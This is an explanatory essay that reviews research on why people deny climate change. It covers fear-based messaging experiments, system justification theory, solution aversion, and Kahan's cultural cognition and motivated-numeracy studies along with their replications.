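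### Tests on thousands of people

Many climate messages are alarming, so if alarm often caused disbelief, we might expect the average message to do badly. In *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) combined 76 experiments with a total of 76,033 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes in the intended direction by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to put about 53% of the people who received a message above the average of those who did not. Rode and colleagues also estimated that the true effect of a new message would probably fall between −0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations, so a message could backfire slightly but is unlikely to backfire badly.

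Neither the type of message nor people's political affiliation significantly changed the effect. This counts against any theory that conservatives regularly recoil from climate messages, whether out of fear or loyalty. But the meta-analysis included too few studies of emotion to separate fear from hope, so the average could hide a harmful effect of frightening messages. Rode and colleagues also found that messages designed to create doubt, such as misinformation, had stronger effects than messages designed to increase belief. Giving people reasons to doubt the science appears to produce skeptics more reliably than frightening them does.

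Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment to include a deliberately frightening message, comparing eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention aimed to arouse negative emotions by describing the dire effects of climate change. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that this message made people 12% more willing to share climate information on social media, the biggest increase from any intervention. However, it reduced support for climate policy among climate skeptics, and it reduced the number of trees that people in the sample as a whole earned for planting.

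People earned the trees by doing a deliberately tedious task. They ticked every two-digit number with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page completed. Participants could stop whenever they liked, so the task measures effort better than a question about good intentions does, although someone might also stop because the message had left them too miserable to concentrate.

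The drop in skeptics' support for policy is the closest any of the large experiments came to a backfire, but fear may not have caused it. Skeptics may have opposed the policies more because they found the message exaggerated and resented the attempt to scare them. Support for a policy can also fall without any change in what people believe about the climate.

The increase in sharing does not fit the idea that frightened people avoid the subject. In Bygdaby, fear and guilt went with silence, but in this study the frightening message made people more willing to bring up climate change. To explain this, members of the research team imagined, in an essay for Resilience, a person who concludes that everyone is doomed, posts catastrophic memes and stays on the couch on election day. That person has given up but still believes in climate change.

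In the same experiment, the intervention that raised belief most, by an average of 2.3%, was a message emphasizing that climate change affects people here and now. This result is even harder for the dread account to explain, because bringing a danger closer should make it more frightening and so lead at least some people to deny it.

The project also asked 418 participants in Britain to rate how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment, including fear, dread, guilt and helplessness. Together with gender, these ratings accounted for 5.7% of the variance in climate belief, and no single emotion was a significant predictor. But belief averaged 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, which left little variation to explain. The survey included so few skeptics that it provides almost no evidence about them.

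Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among people who felt more dread. If dread is overwhelming fear, this fits the extended parallel process model, in which strong fear without a remedy leads people to turn away. There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers ran 30 tests, covering ten emotions and three outcomes, and found three significant results, when about 1.5 would be expected by chance. Participants also rated their emotions after reading a message and answering the policy questions, so their answers could have affected their mood. And the researchers asked how people felt in general, so the dread they reported may not have been about climate change.

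### Skeptics who read the news

Most people in these experiments already accepted the science, but the dread account is meant to explain people who don't. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) tested only skeptics. They first collected 60 real news articles about climate change and asked other people to predict how skeptics would react to them. Climate advocates expected the articles to make no difference. Skeptics expected them to reduce other skeptics' concern by about half a standard deviation.

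The researchers then randomly assigned skeptics to read one of the 60 articles or an article on an unrelated subject, such as space exploration. In the final sample of 935 people, those who read about climate change ended up 0.23 standard deviations more concerned about it. That is nearly three times the average effect in Rode and colleagues' meta-analysis. In the sample as a whole, support for climate policy, willingness to change behavior and donations to environmental groups did not change.

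This is strong evidence against the idea that skeptics harden their views whenever they encounter the facts. It is weaker evidence against the dread account, because the articles did not frighten people much. Tohidi and colleagues asked participants about ten emotions and found no significant overall change in the positive or negative emotions. The articles raised belief by informing people, and an article that terrified them might have had a different effect.

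The most committed skeptics reported slightly more negative emotion after reading about the climate (p = 0.071), and their beliefs changed less than those of milder skeptics. This hints that fear may have made them resist the message. But the emotion questionnaire counts hostility as a negative emotion along with fear, and reading an article they disagree with is likely to irritate committed skeptics. Even this group moved toward accepting the science.

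### What kind of denial fear might cause

The evidence that fear causes literal denial is weak. It consists of two small experiments by Feinberg and Willer, one of which did not vary how frightened people were, and a delayed effect that Gerber and Anaki found in 49 Republicans after a questionable adjustment. Interpretive denial has hardly been tested separately. Gerber and Anaki's scale combined items about how serious climate change is with items about whether humans cause it, so a change in the total score could reflect either one.

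There is somewhat better evidence that fear causes implicatory denial. In Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment, people who read the frightening message did less of a tedious task that helped the climate, but there is no sign that they had stopped believing in climate change. That resembles what Norgaard found in Norway. Whether it counts as denial depends on why they stopped. A person who gives up on the task after 120 numbers because the situation seems hopeless may be facing the facts as she understands them, even if she is wrong about what can still be done.

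A defender of the dread account could object that all of these experiments are too brief. Participants spend a few minutes with a video or an article, whereas someone who has worried about the climate for ten years may have had time to talk himself out of believing in the danger. Researchers can't ethically terrify people for ten years, and they would struggle to find a comparison group that had heard nothing about climate change. They could, however, follow the same people over several years. If fear slowly turns into disbelief, those who start out frightened and helpless should become more skeptical than equally liberal or conservative people who start out calm.

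## Defending the existing order and disliking the remedy

Frightening people about climate change seldom makes them doubt that it is real. But people who accept the science may also have to accept that the economy and government they depend on have done great harm and must change. System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, explains denial as a way to avoid those conclusions. Solution aversion is the simpler idea that people deny a problem because they dislike the remedy.

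### Why people might defend the system they live in

According to the theory, believing that society is fair, legitimate and stable can meet three needs. Jost, Langer and colleagues describe them as needs to reduce uncertainty, reduce threat and share a view of reality with mainstream society. Someone who thinks that hard work pays off knows roughly what to expect from life, has less reason to fear ruin and can agree with most of the neighbors. Jost and colleagues argue that these needs give conservatism a psychological advantage, because conservatives defend existing arrangements.

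People also justify themselves and their groups, and Jacquet, Dietrich and Jost (2014), in *The ideological divide and climate change opinion*, apply all three motives to climate change. Suppose a coal miner rejects climate science. If he does so because he has argued against it for years and hates to be wrong, he is defending himself. If he does so because his friends and his party reject it, he is defending his group. If he does so because he can't believe that the American economy would damage the climate, he is defending the system. Jost adds that people sometimes defend the system against their own interests. A badly paid worker, for example, might insist that wages are fair.

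Researchers measure the motive with a questionnaire of eight statements, which people usually rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Two of the statements are "Everyone has a fair shot at wealth and happiness" and "In general, the American political system operates as it should." A separate scale covers the economy, with statements such as "If people work hard, they almost always get what they want."

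If faith in the system relieves anxiety, people should cling to that faith more when a threat to the system makes them anxious. Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith argued in 2010 that climate change is such a threat because admitting the problem means admitting that the system may not be fair or legitimate, and solving it means changing the system.

The theory therefore combines the dread and identity accounts. People's ideology determines what they deny, but they hold that ideology partly because it keeps anxiety down. The anxiety need not be about the climate. A man who has never pictured a flooded city may deny climate change so that he can keep feeling that his country is well run. In Australian surveys that Jacquet and colleagues describe, people who justified the economic system more strongly had fewer negative feelings about climate change. This fits the idea that justifying the system is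 soothing, but these people may also have felt less bad because they saw no problem.

### Is it more than conservatism?

Feygina and colleagues reported three studies. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Kim, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the first two. In both, people who scored higher on system justification were more likely to deny environmental problems, and in the second they also did less for the environment. Conservatives, men and people who identified strongly with their country were more likely to deny the problems too, and differences in system justification statistically explained these patterns.

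A set of French correlations shows why mediation can't settle whether politics or system justification comes first. Labarre and Felonneau (2022), in *Environmental threat in France*, gave questionnaires to 148 students. Right-wing politics correlated at 0.34 with system justification and at 0.24 with environmental denial, and system justification correlated at 0.27 with denial. Among students with equal system justification, the link between politics and denial would be

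(0.24 − 0.34 × 0.27) / (1 − 0.34²) ≈ 0.17.

The link between politics and denial has fallen by 0.07, so system justification mediates about 30% of it. But the same calculation also works if we assume the reverse order, in which seeing society as fair makes people right-wing, and being right-wing makes them deny environmental problems. The link between system justification and denial then falls from 0.27 to 0.21, and politics mediates about 21% of it. The calculation can't show which order is right, but it can count against a theory. System justification would have been a poor explanation of the link between politics and denial if students with the same politics had denied environmental problems equally, whatever they thought of the system.

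System justification may also be too close to conservatism to explain why conservatism is linked with denial. Conservative politicians often say that people who work hard get what they want, a claim that is also an item on the economic scale. If the scale measures one part of conservatism, the mediation result shows only that this part is more closely linked with denial than the rest.

The general scale is less open to this objection, because whether people think the system works may depend on who is running it. Labarre and Felonneau cite a survey of 22,777 French people in which those on the left justified the system slightly more than those on the right (r = −0.17), although their own students showed the opposite pattern. If the survey is right, France can help test the two explanations. Denial should be more common on the French left if it comes from defending the system, but more common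 on the right if it comes from identity and parties there oppose climate policy. Labarre and Felonneau report that supporters of the main right-wing parties are less concerned about the environment, which favors the identity account. But the correlation is weak, and being less concerned isn't the same as denying climate change.

Studies that test politics and system justification together haven't settled which matters more. In Labarre and Felonneau's first group of students, system justification predicted denial and politics narrowly failed to (p = 0.051). In a second group of 144, politics predicted denial and system justification did not. PsyPost's *Conservative ideology is a robust and reliable predictor of antiscientific attitudes* (2021) covers an American study by Flávio Azevedo and Jost that compared the two alongside religiosity, authoritarianism and a preference for social hierarchy.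 Azevedo called for replications with better measures of attitudes toward science, including complete scales. Better measures of politics and system justification would help too, because when researchers use two closely related traits to predict the same thing, the one they measure more accurately tends to look like the stronger predictor.

### What happens when the system is under threat

Hennes, Feygina and Jost tested the theory more directly with an experiment. They had people read a newspaper article about climate change, then led some to believe that the political system had a strong effect on their lives and others that it had a weak one. Under the theory, people who feel dependent on a system should be more motivated to think well of it. According to the team's article for the Association for Psychological Science, those who felt more dependent became more skeptical about climate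 change and misremembered the newspaper article in ways that excused the system, such as recalling that humans caused a smaller share of carbon emissions than it had stated.

In another experiment, the team's assistants stopped pedestrians in a New York park in summer and asked them to guess the temperature. Pedestrians who had been made to feel dependent on the system gave lower guesses. This result is surprising because a warm day in New York doesn't imply any criticism of American society, and it needs independent replication before it can be treated as strong evidence. PsyPost reports that Hennes asked for more research on economic worries and climate skepticism because the samples in her experiments were relatively small. She also suggested that reassuring people about the economy might help them take the science more seriously.

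Labarre and Felonneau tested whether people defend the system more when told that climate change endangers it, which is different from being told that they depend on it. They showed students a landscape video of less than two minutes. Some saw it with a text warning that France would soon have to change its laws and institutions, some with a text about gravity, and some with no text. The students who read the warning did not defend the system more. They scored 3.50 on system justification, against 3.79 and 3.82 in the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. They also did not deny environmental problems more.

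The second experiment replaced the warning about France with one about the students' own habits. Labarre and Felonneau again report no significant effect, but the averages they give for the three groups (2.71, 2.50 and 2.05) are hard to reconcile with their overall average of 2.62, so this result is less trustworthy. Both experiments also had too few students to detect a small effect. Most of the participants were young women who leaned left, and the researchers did not check whether the videos made them feel threatened. The experiments are weak evidence against the theory, but they don't support its claim that climate change makes people defend the system.

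### Making environmentalism patriotic

If people reject environmentalism because it seems to attack their society, presenting it as a defense of that society should make them more receptive. Feygina and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 41 students at New York University. All the students read a statement that a person's well-being depends heavily on the country they live in, then two bland sentences about environmental research. Some then read that "being pro-environmental allows us to protect and preserve the American way of life" and that conserving the country's resources is patriotic.

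Among students who did not read the patriotic lines, those who justified the system more had weaker intentions to help the environment and were less likely to sign environmental petitions. Among those who did read them, this relationship disappeared. The relationship differed significantly between the two groups for both intentions and petitions (p = 0.03), but the separate effects on strong and weak system justifiers were less certain. On a nine-point scale of intentions, the patriotic lines raised the scores of strong justifiers by an estimated 1.4 points (p = 0.09) and lowered those of weak ones by 1.0 point (p > 0.10). Feygina and colleagues treated the first result as an effect and the second as no effect. But the study had only 41 students, and the lines may have put off critics of the system as much as they won over its defenders.

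Kim and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated the experiment with 567 American adults. This time the patriotic lines made no difference to how system justification related to intentions. The statistic for that difference was 0.05 (p = 0.67), compared with 0.95 in the original. The petitions gave a more mixed result. Kim and colleagues also added a group that read nothing before answering the questions, and estimated how many people in each group would agree to sign at least four of seven petitions.

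| What people read first | Weaker system justifiers | Stronger system justifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 40% |
| Dependence on one's country | 61% | 35% |
| Dependence on one's country, then the patriotic lines | 48% | 50% |

On these figures, the patriotic lines gained about as many signatures from stronger system justifiers as they lost from weaker ones. Even the gain is doubtful. When Kim and colleagues counted the petitions each person agreed to sign instead of grouping people into three categories, the patriotic lines drew more signatures than the dependence text only among people who scored above about 7.5 out of 9 on system justification, and few people score that high. The patriotic lines also had no reliable advantage over reading nothing.

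Comparison with the group that read nothing revealed another problem for the theory. In that group, people who justified the system more had weaker intentions to help the environment, as in earlier studies. The theory predicted that reminding people that they depended on their country would strengthen this relationship, but among those who read the reminder it disappeared. Kim and colleagues found that, among people who justified the system less, those who had read both the reminder and the patriotic lines had lower intentions than those who had read nothing (4.30 against 4.97). A message designed to win over defenders of the system may therefore discourage some of the people most willing to act.

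The "stronger" system justifiers in this study scored about 5.4, just above the midpoint of 5, and the average was 3.8. The sample leaned liberal, but Kim and colleagues cite a study of 19 countries in which only China's average was above the midpoint. If most people reject the statements on the scale, the motive to defend the system is either weaker than the theory suggests or not something people readily report.

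*Effects of system-sanctioned framing on climate awareness and environmental action* (Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion with a much larger test. It used data from the eleven-intervention experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, which included a longer patriotic message. In a nationally representative American sample, the message increased belief in climate change, support for environmental policies and willingness to share climate information among both liberals and conservatives.

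Published accounts differ on the size of the effects. Reynolds (2024), in *Here's why we should frame being green as red, white, and blue*, reports increases of 18% in belief, 12% in policy support and 13% in sharing among Americans, and of 7%, 3% and 14% across all 63 countries. Kim and colleagues put the 63-country increases at 0.85%, 0.74% and 5.81%. Reynolds's figures may be standardized effects written as percentages, so that "18%" means 0.18 standard deviations. If so, about 57% of the Americans who read the message scored above the average belief of those who had not, and across all 63 countries the message did about as well as the average climate message in Rode and colleagues' meta-analysis.

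Mason and colleagues found that the message had moderate success in some countries, including Brazil, France and Israel, but backfired in Germany, Belgium and Russia. They describe the comparison of countries as exploratory. Testing three outcomes in each of 63 countries would produce about nine significant results by chance, so the results for individual countries are weak evidence until replicated.

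It is also unclear whether the message worked by appealing to system justification. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* quotes the message, including its claims that floods put a quarter of Americans at risk of losing their homes and that wildfires threaten millions. The comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. People may have ignored the patriotism and responded to the news about floods and fires, as they did to the experiment's here-and-now message.

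The theory predicts that a patriotic message will work best on people who want to defend the system, and in the United States conservatives should be more likely than liberals to want that. But Mason and colleagues found that the message worked on both groups. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, an analysis of 51,224 participants, found that none of the eleven interventions affected liberals' and conservatives' beliefs significantly differently. Kim and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the patriotic message increased policy support only among liberals and led conservatives to put less effort into the tree-planting task. The message may be useful for raising belief a little, but this is a poor result for a message meant to get conservatives to act.

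### When the cure is the threat

Feygina and colleagues' second reason for denial, that solving the problem means changing the system, could be enough on its own. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argue that people may be averse to the solutions rather than the problem itself. A business owner who expects climate policy to bring new taxes has a motive to doubt climate forecasts, even if she has no particular faith in American institutions and does not fear climate change.

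Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, together with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22% thought temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for instance through innovative green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy.

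Both versions gave the same forecast, so the danger of warming can't explain the difference. That favors solution aversion over the dread account, unless Republicans felt less helpless with new technology because they thought it more likely to work. Researchers would need to test a remedy that Republicans strongly dislike but believe would work to separate the two explanations. If belief in warming still fell, helplessness could not be the reason.

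Ordinary distrust of the source might also explain why people responded to the remedy. A text that goes from a frightening forecast to a tax may look as if someone wrote it to sell the tax. A reader who suspects this may reasonably discount the forecast, even without wishing it to be false.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, and not all of them were Republicans. If 60 Republicans had been split evenly between the two versions, the 33-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The answers also concern how much the planet will warm, so a Republican who expected two degrees would count as disagreeing without denying that warming is happening. This makes the experiment better evidence about interpretive denial than about literal denial.

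Campbell and Kay, who write that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," found a similar pattern among liberals. When a proposed response to violent home break-ins involved looser gun laws, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how common break-ins were. Solution aversion therefore doesn't depend on a special conservative tendency to reject science, or on a danger as large as climate change.

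Even the name of a remedy can affect whether people accept it. Jacquet and colleagues describe an experiment in which 337 Americans chose between an ordinary airline ticket and a more expensive one that included a charge for carbon emissions. Among Republicans, 56% chose the more expensive ticket when the charge was called an "offset", and 23% did when it was called a "tax". The participants were choosing a ticket, not judging the science, but the experiment makes it more plausible that a disliked word could turn Republicans against a climate message.

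Later work suggests that liking a remedy can make a problem seem more serious. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, took issues that did not divide liberals and conservatives and paired them with remedies that one side favored. Across four experiments, people rated a problem as less serious when they disliked the remedy and more serious when they liked it. One experiment suggested that this happens partly because people believe any gain for one party is a loss for the other. By the same reasoning, some liberals may worry about climate change partly because they already favor regulation, although Democrats in the 2014 experiment believed the forecast equally whichever remedy it was paired with.

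Because researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, something else about Republicans may explain how they respond to a remedy. For example, if free-market messages persuaded older people more than younger ones, and Republicans were older on average, the messages would seem to work better on Republicans even if party had no effect. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, reanalyzed 10 studies that compared how supporters of different parties responded to messages. The party differences often became unreliable once the analysis accounted for such traits.

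## Group values and the reading of evidence

A carbon tax gives the owner of a trucking company a reason to doubt climate science, but many doubters have no such stake. A retired teacher who would hardly notice the tax may still think warming is a hoax because everyone she respects thinks so. According to Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, people judge risks by their group's values, and accepting climate science would threaten this teacher's place among her friends, regardless of its effect on her income or peace of mind.

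### From values to judgments of risk

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that the dangers people worry about depend on the kind of society they want. Some of their evidence came from American environmental groups. According to *The role of worldviews in the governance of sustainable mobility*, they thought the more hierarchical Sierra Club was willing to balance conservation against economic demands, while the more egalitarian Friends of the Earth tended to emphasize possible disasters.

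Kahan and his collaborators turned the idea into a questionnaire for individuals. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked people how far they agreed with 12 statements, six for each of two scales. One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People score as hierarchical if they agree that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" and as egalitarian if they want wealth spread more equally. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and measures whether people think the government should leave individuals alone or limit their choices for the good of society.

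According to the theory, hierarchical individualists, who score high on both scales, admire commerce and industry. If the public came to see emissions as dangerous, governments would have grounds to restrict industry, so hierarchical individualists are inclined to think the danger is small. Egalitarian communitarians, who score low on both scales, blame commerce for inequality and find it easy to believe that it does harm. Over time, each group's position becomes a sign of membership. People then protect that position, mostly without noticing, by looking for evidence that supports it and finding fault with evidence against it. This is called identity-protective reasoning.

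The theory's early steps resemble solution aversion, since hierarchical individualists dislike the likely remedy, regulation. The theory adds that doubt can become a sign of loyalty to the group. Once it has, even a hierarchical individualist who doesn't mind regulation has a reason to doubt climate change.

Few facts become signs of group membership. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections. They expect people in all groups to end up believing roughly what the evidence supports when a fact doesn't signal membership in a group.

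### Why it might pay to be wrong

Kahan argues that identity-protective reasoning can be rational for the person who does it. He and his colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his coworkers he is anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Each might lose friends but would have no effect on the climate.

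To illustrate the argument, suppose a strong climate policy would be worth $20,000 to the refinery worker over his lifetime, and falling out with his coworkers would be as bad for him as losing $1,000.

| | The country adopts the policy | The country does not |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts the science | $19,000 | −$1,000 |
| He rejects the science | $20,000 | $0 |

Whatever the country does, he is $1,000 better off rejecting the science. Accepting it could leave him better off only if his opinion changed what the country did, which would be worth $20,000 to him. If the chance of that were one in 10 million, accepting the science would gain him an average of a fifth of a cent. The chance would have to be better than one in 20 for the average gain to exceed the $1,000 he would lose.

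But if everyone reasons as he does, the country doesn't adopt the policy and everyone gets nothing. If they all accepted the science, they would get the policy without falling out over it, so each would be $20,000 better off. Kahan and colleagues call this a tragedy of the "risk-perception commons", by analogy with herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow.

The argument has a gap. The $1,000 depends on what the man says, not on what he believes, so he could accept the science and keep quiet about it. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people also want to avoid dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with their loyalties. That is plausible, but it means that the harm from dissent is partly psychological.

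Kahan and colleagues also did not measure how much people lose by dissenting from their group. Most Americans rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, so many of them could probably change their minds without anyone finding out. Some may keep quiet because they fear a quarrel, but their silence already protects them, so they have less need to deceive themselves. Kahan and colleagues offered the argument as a provisional interpretation that needed experimental tests.

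### Does knowing more science help?

If people doubt climate change because they don't understand the science, those who understand more science should worry more. Kahan and colleagues tested this in January 2010 on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). Eight questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, measured science literacy. Another 14 measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Only 12% worked out that the ball costs 5 cents.

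People who knew more science were no more worried about climate change. The correlation between concern and science literacy was −0.05, and between concern and numeracy −0.09, so each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, later reported this result as test scores. People who were less concerned answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, and those who were more concerned answered 12.3.

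Values mattered far more. People in the more hierarchical half of one value scale and the more individualist half of the other rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those in the opposite half of both scales rated it at 7.4. Adding the two scales to the analysis raised the share of variance explained from 1% to 30%.

The best-known result is that the relationship between knowledge and worry about climate change depended on people's values. Among egalitarian communitarians, people with higher scores in science and numeracy were slightly more worried (r = 0.08), and among hierarchical individualists they were slightly less worried (r = −0.12). The two groups therefore disagreed most among their most knowledgeable members, as we would expect if knowledgeable people are better at defending their group's position. The Cultural Cognition Project's account of the study quotes the psychologist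 Daniel Kahneman as saying that "system 2 is just the spokesperson for system 1," where system 1 is fast, intuitive thinking and system 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

The widening was small. Based on the coefficients that Kahan and colleagues report, the gap between fairly typical members of the two groups was about 4.7 points among people with low science and numeracy scores and 5.6 points among those with high scores. Allowing for this widening raised the explained variance only from 30% to 31%, and the result was barely significant (p ≈ 0.045). Most of the disagreement would remain even if scientific knowledge had no effect on it.

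The link between knowing more science and a wider gap is also a correlation. People who know more science may follow politics more closely and have a clearer idea of what their side believes, without being any better at twisting evidence. Kahan and colleagues found a similar widening over nuclear power, although there people with higher scores generally saw less risk. Finding the pattern twice makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't explain why the gap widens.

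### Skin cream and gun control

For the 2017 paper, Kahan and colleagues tested how people read evidence by giving 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and then a table of made-up results. Some people saw results from a skin cream trial, in a table like this one.

| | Rash got worse | Rash got better |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to help. Of the patients who used it, 75 out of 298 (25%) got better, compared with 21 out of 128 (16%) of those who did not. Proportions are the right comparison because the two groups differ in size. The cream looks harmful at first glance because 223 users got worse, many more than the 75 users who got better or the 107 non-users who got worse. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream looked helpful at first glance but was associated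 with a higher proportion of rashes getting worse.

The remaining participants saw these numbers in a study of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In one version, the right answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall, which liberals would like. In the other, the right answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise, which conservatives would like. Across all versions, 59% of people gave the wrong answer.

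Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics, but on the gun ban problem numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. For example, when the ban was associated with less crime, a highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32 percentage points more likely to get the answer right than a less numerate one. When the ban was associated with more crime, the advantage was only 11 points, and the true difference could easily have been zero.

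Kahan and colleagues think this happens because people check their first impressions selectively. If a numerate liberal's first impression is that the ban increased crime, she doesn't like the answer, so she works out the proportions and finds the mistake. If her first impression is that the ban reduced crime, she is satisfied and stops. A less numerate liberal may be just as unhappy with an unwelcome answer but can't find the mistake.

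People were therefore more likely to find the right answer when their politics favored it than when their politics favored the wrong one, by 45 points among the highly numerate and 25 points among the less numerate. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the "motivated numeracy" effect. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true effect could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Only about a tenth of the sample counted as highly numerate, which meant getting seven of nine questions right. That left about 14 highly numerate people for each combination of political side and table version, of which there were eight. The estimate therefore relies heavily on a statistical model that uses the less numerate participants' answers to help predict those of the highly numerate.

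Even if the effect is real, loyalty may not be the cause. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, object that people loyal to different parties also tend to hold different prior beliefs about the world. Someone who has read several studies in which gun bans failed has good reason to check a table that seems to show a ban working, whatever her friends think. Kahan and colleagues' own study supports this objection, since people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to get the right answer when that answer was that crime had increased. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political views expected the ban to be ineffective. Expectations can therefore affect how people read a table even when their party gives them no reason to prefer one answer.

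### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The first dispute over replication was mostly about sample size. In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* that people's politics biased how they read data, but that more numerate people were no more biased than others. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a blog post, reproduces the emails that followed. Kahan objected that the study had too few people, with too little variety in politics and numeracy, to test his result. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman first said much the same, then stood by the claim, arguing that each participant had done more tasks and that the study had found "very systematic effects, not just random noise."

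Kahan was right about the sample. A reader of the post put it at 55 people, and Sloman conceded that few were conservatives. Giving each person more tasks measures that person more precisely, but a study with hardly any numerate conservatives can't show how they behave. A guest post on Kahan's site added that when a replication changes the method, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the change or from an unreliable effect.

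Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to address these objections in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They registered their plans in advance, recruited 2,355 people from a high-quality representative panel and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers as in the original experiment.

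People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. This advantage was practically the same for people with high and low numeracy (p = 0.94 for the difference), and numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the advantage was larger in the less numerate half (19 points) than in the more numerate half (2 points), although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Only about 470 people saw the gun control table, slightly fewer than in the original, so this result is less certain than the overall one.

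Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts by other researchers to reproduce the effect. Six failed, three had mixed results, and one succeeded, an Australian experiment about climate change by Nurse and Grant. Stagnaro and colleagues count a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) as mixed, though others have described it as a failure. It would be odd for so many teams to miss an effect as large as 20 points if it were common, even if Kahan could fairly dismiss some of the smaller studies.

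Results on climate change are also less clear than the Australian experiment suggests. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, people judged evidence about climate change partly by whether it agreed with their attitudes. Numerate people were better at telling the results of two fictitious studies apart. Numeracy did not significantly change how much attitudes biased judgments, but the data were too weak to rule out an effect.

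The ordinary bias has held up. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people still did about 8 points better when the answer was welcome, even after accounting for what they already believed about the topic. Part of that gap may still come from those beliefs if the survey measured them imperfectly, but the result is good evidence that political identity affects how people read data. The bias is also hard to explain by dread, because it appeared on topics such as taxes, where nobody is trying to avoid thinking about a catastrophe.

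The weaker part of the theory is the claim that good reasoners are the most biased, but the identity account does not depend on it. People might misread evidence to suit their group just as much whether or not they are good with numbers. In research on a wider range of topics, McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found little partisan disagreement on many supposedly contentious scientific issues, and people who reasoned better were generally more likely to accept the science. The first finding is consistent with Kahan's view that few facts become badges of group identity, but the second suggests that reasoning usually brings people closer to scientists' views.

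### What people know and what they say they believe

In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), Kahan asked whether people who reject climate science know what climate scientists think. The paper begins with evolution. In a 2014 survey of 2,000 Americans, among people of average scientific ability, about 80% of the less religious said that humans developed from earlier species of animals, compared with about 30% of the more religious. When the question began with "according to the theory of evolution", the difference disappeared. Many religious people knew what the theory claimed but did not believe it.

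Kahan wrote similar questions about the climate, most of which asked what climate scientists believe. Most people knew that scientists blame carbon dioxide for rising temperatures, and conservative Republicans were as likely to know it as liberal Democrats. A conservative Republican with average knowledge of climate science had a more than 70% chance of knowing that scientists expect flooding on many coasts. The two groups also made the same mistakes. About 80% of liberal Democrats and 70% of conservative Republicans wrongly thought that scientists expect global warming to cause more skin cancer. Only about 10% of each group knew that melting ice at the North Pole, which is already floating, would not raise the sea level.

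Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans were much further apart in their own beliefs. Among people of average scientific ability, nearly 80% of liberal Democrats said humans were warming the planet, compared with fewer than 20% of conservative Republicans. Among people of higher ability, the figures were 90% and 13%. Kahan concludes that a question about belief in climate change measures "who one is", while a question about what scientists think measures "what one knows".

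This counts against ignorance as the main explanation, but other surveys suggest that people know less than Kahan's results imply. In the Yale and George Mason survey, little more than half of Americans knew that most scientists think global warming is happening. Kahan suspects that skeptics hear a question about the scientific consensus as a suggestion that people like them are idiots, and answer to defend their side. He may be right, but a simpler possibility is that some conservatives know what climate scientists say and don't trust them.

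Kahan doubts this, because in other surveys people on both sides say that scientists agree with them. But he thinks consensus questions like these measure loyalty rather than knowledge, so the answers are weak evidence of whether skeptics really think scientists are on their side.

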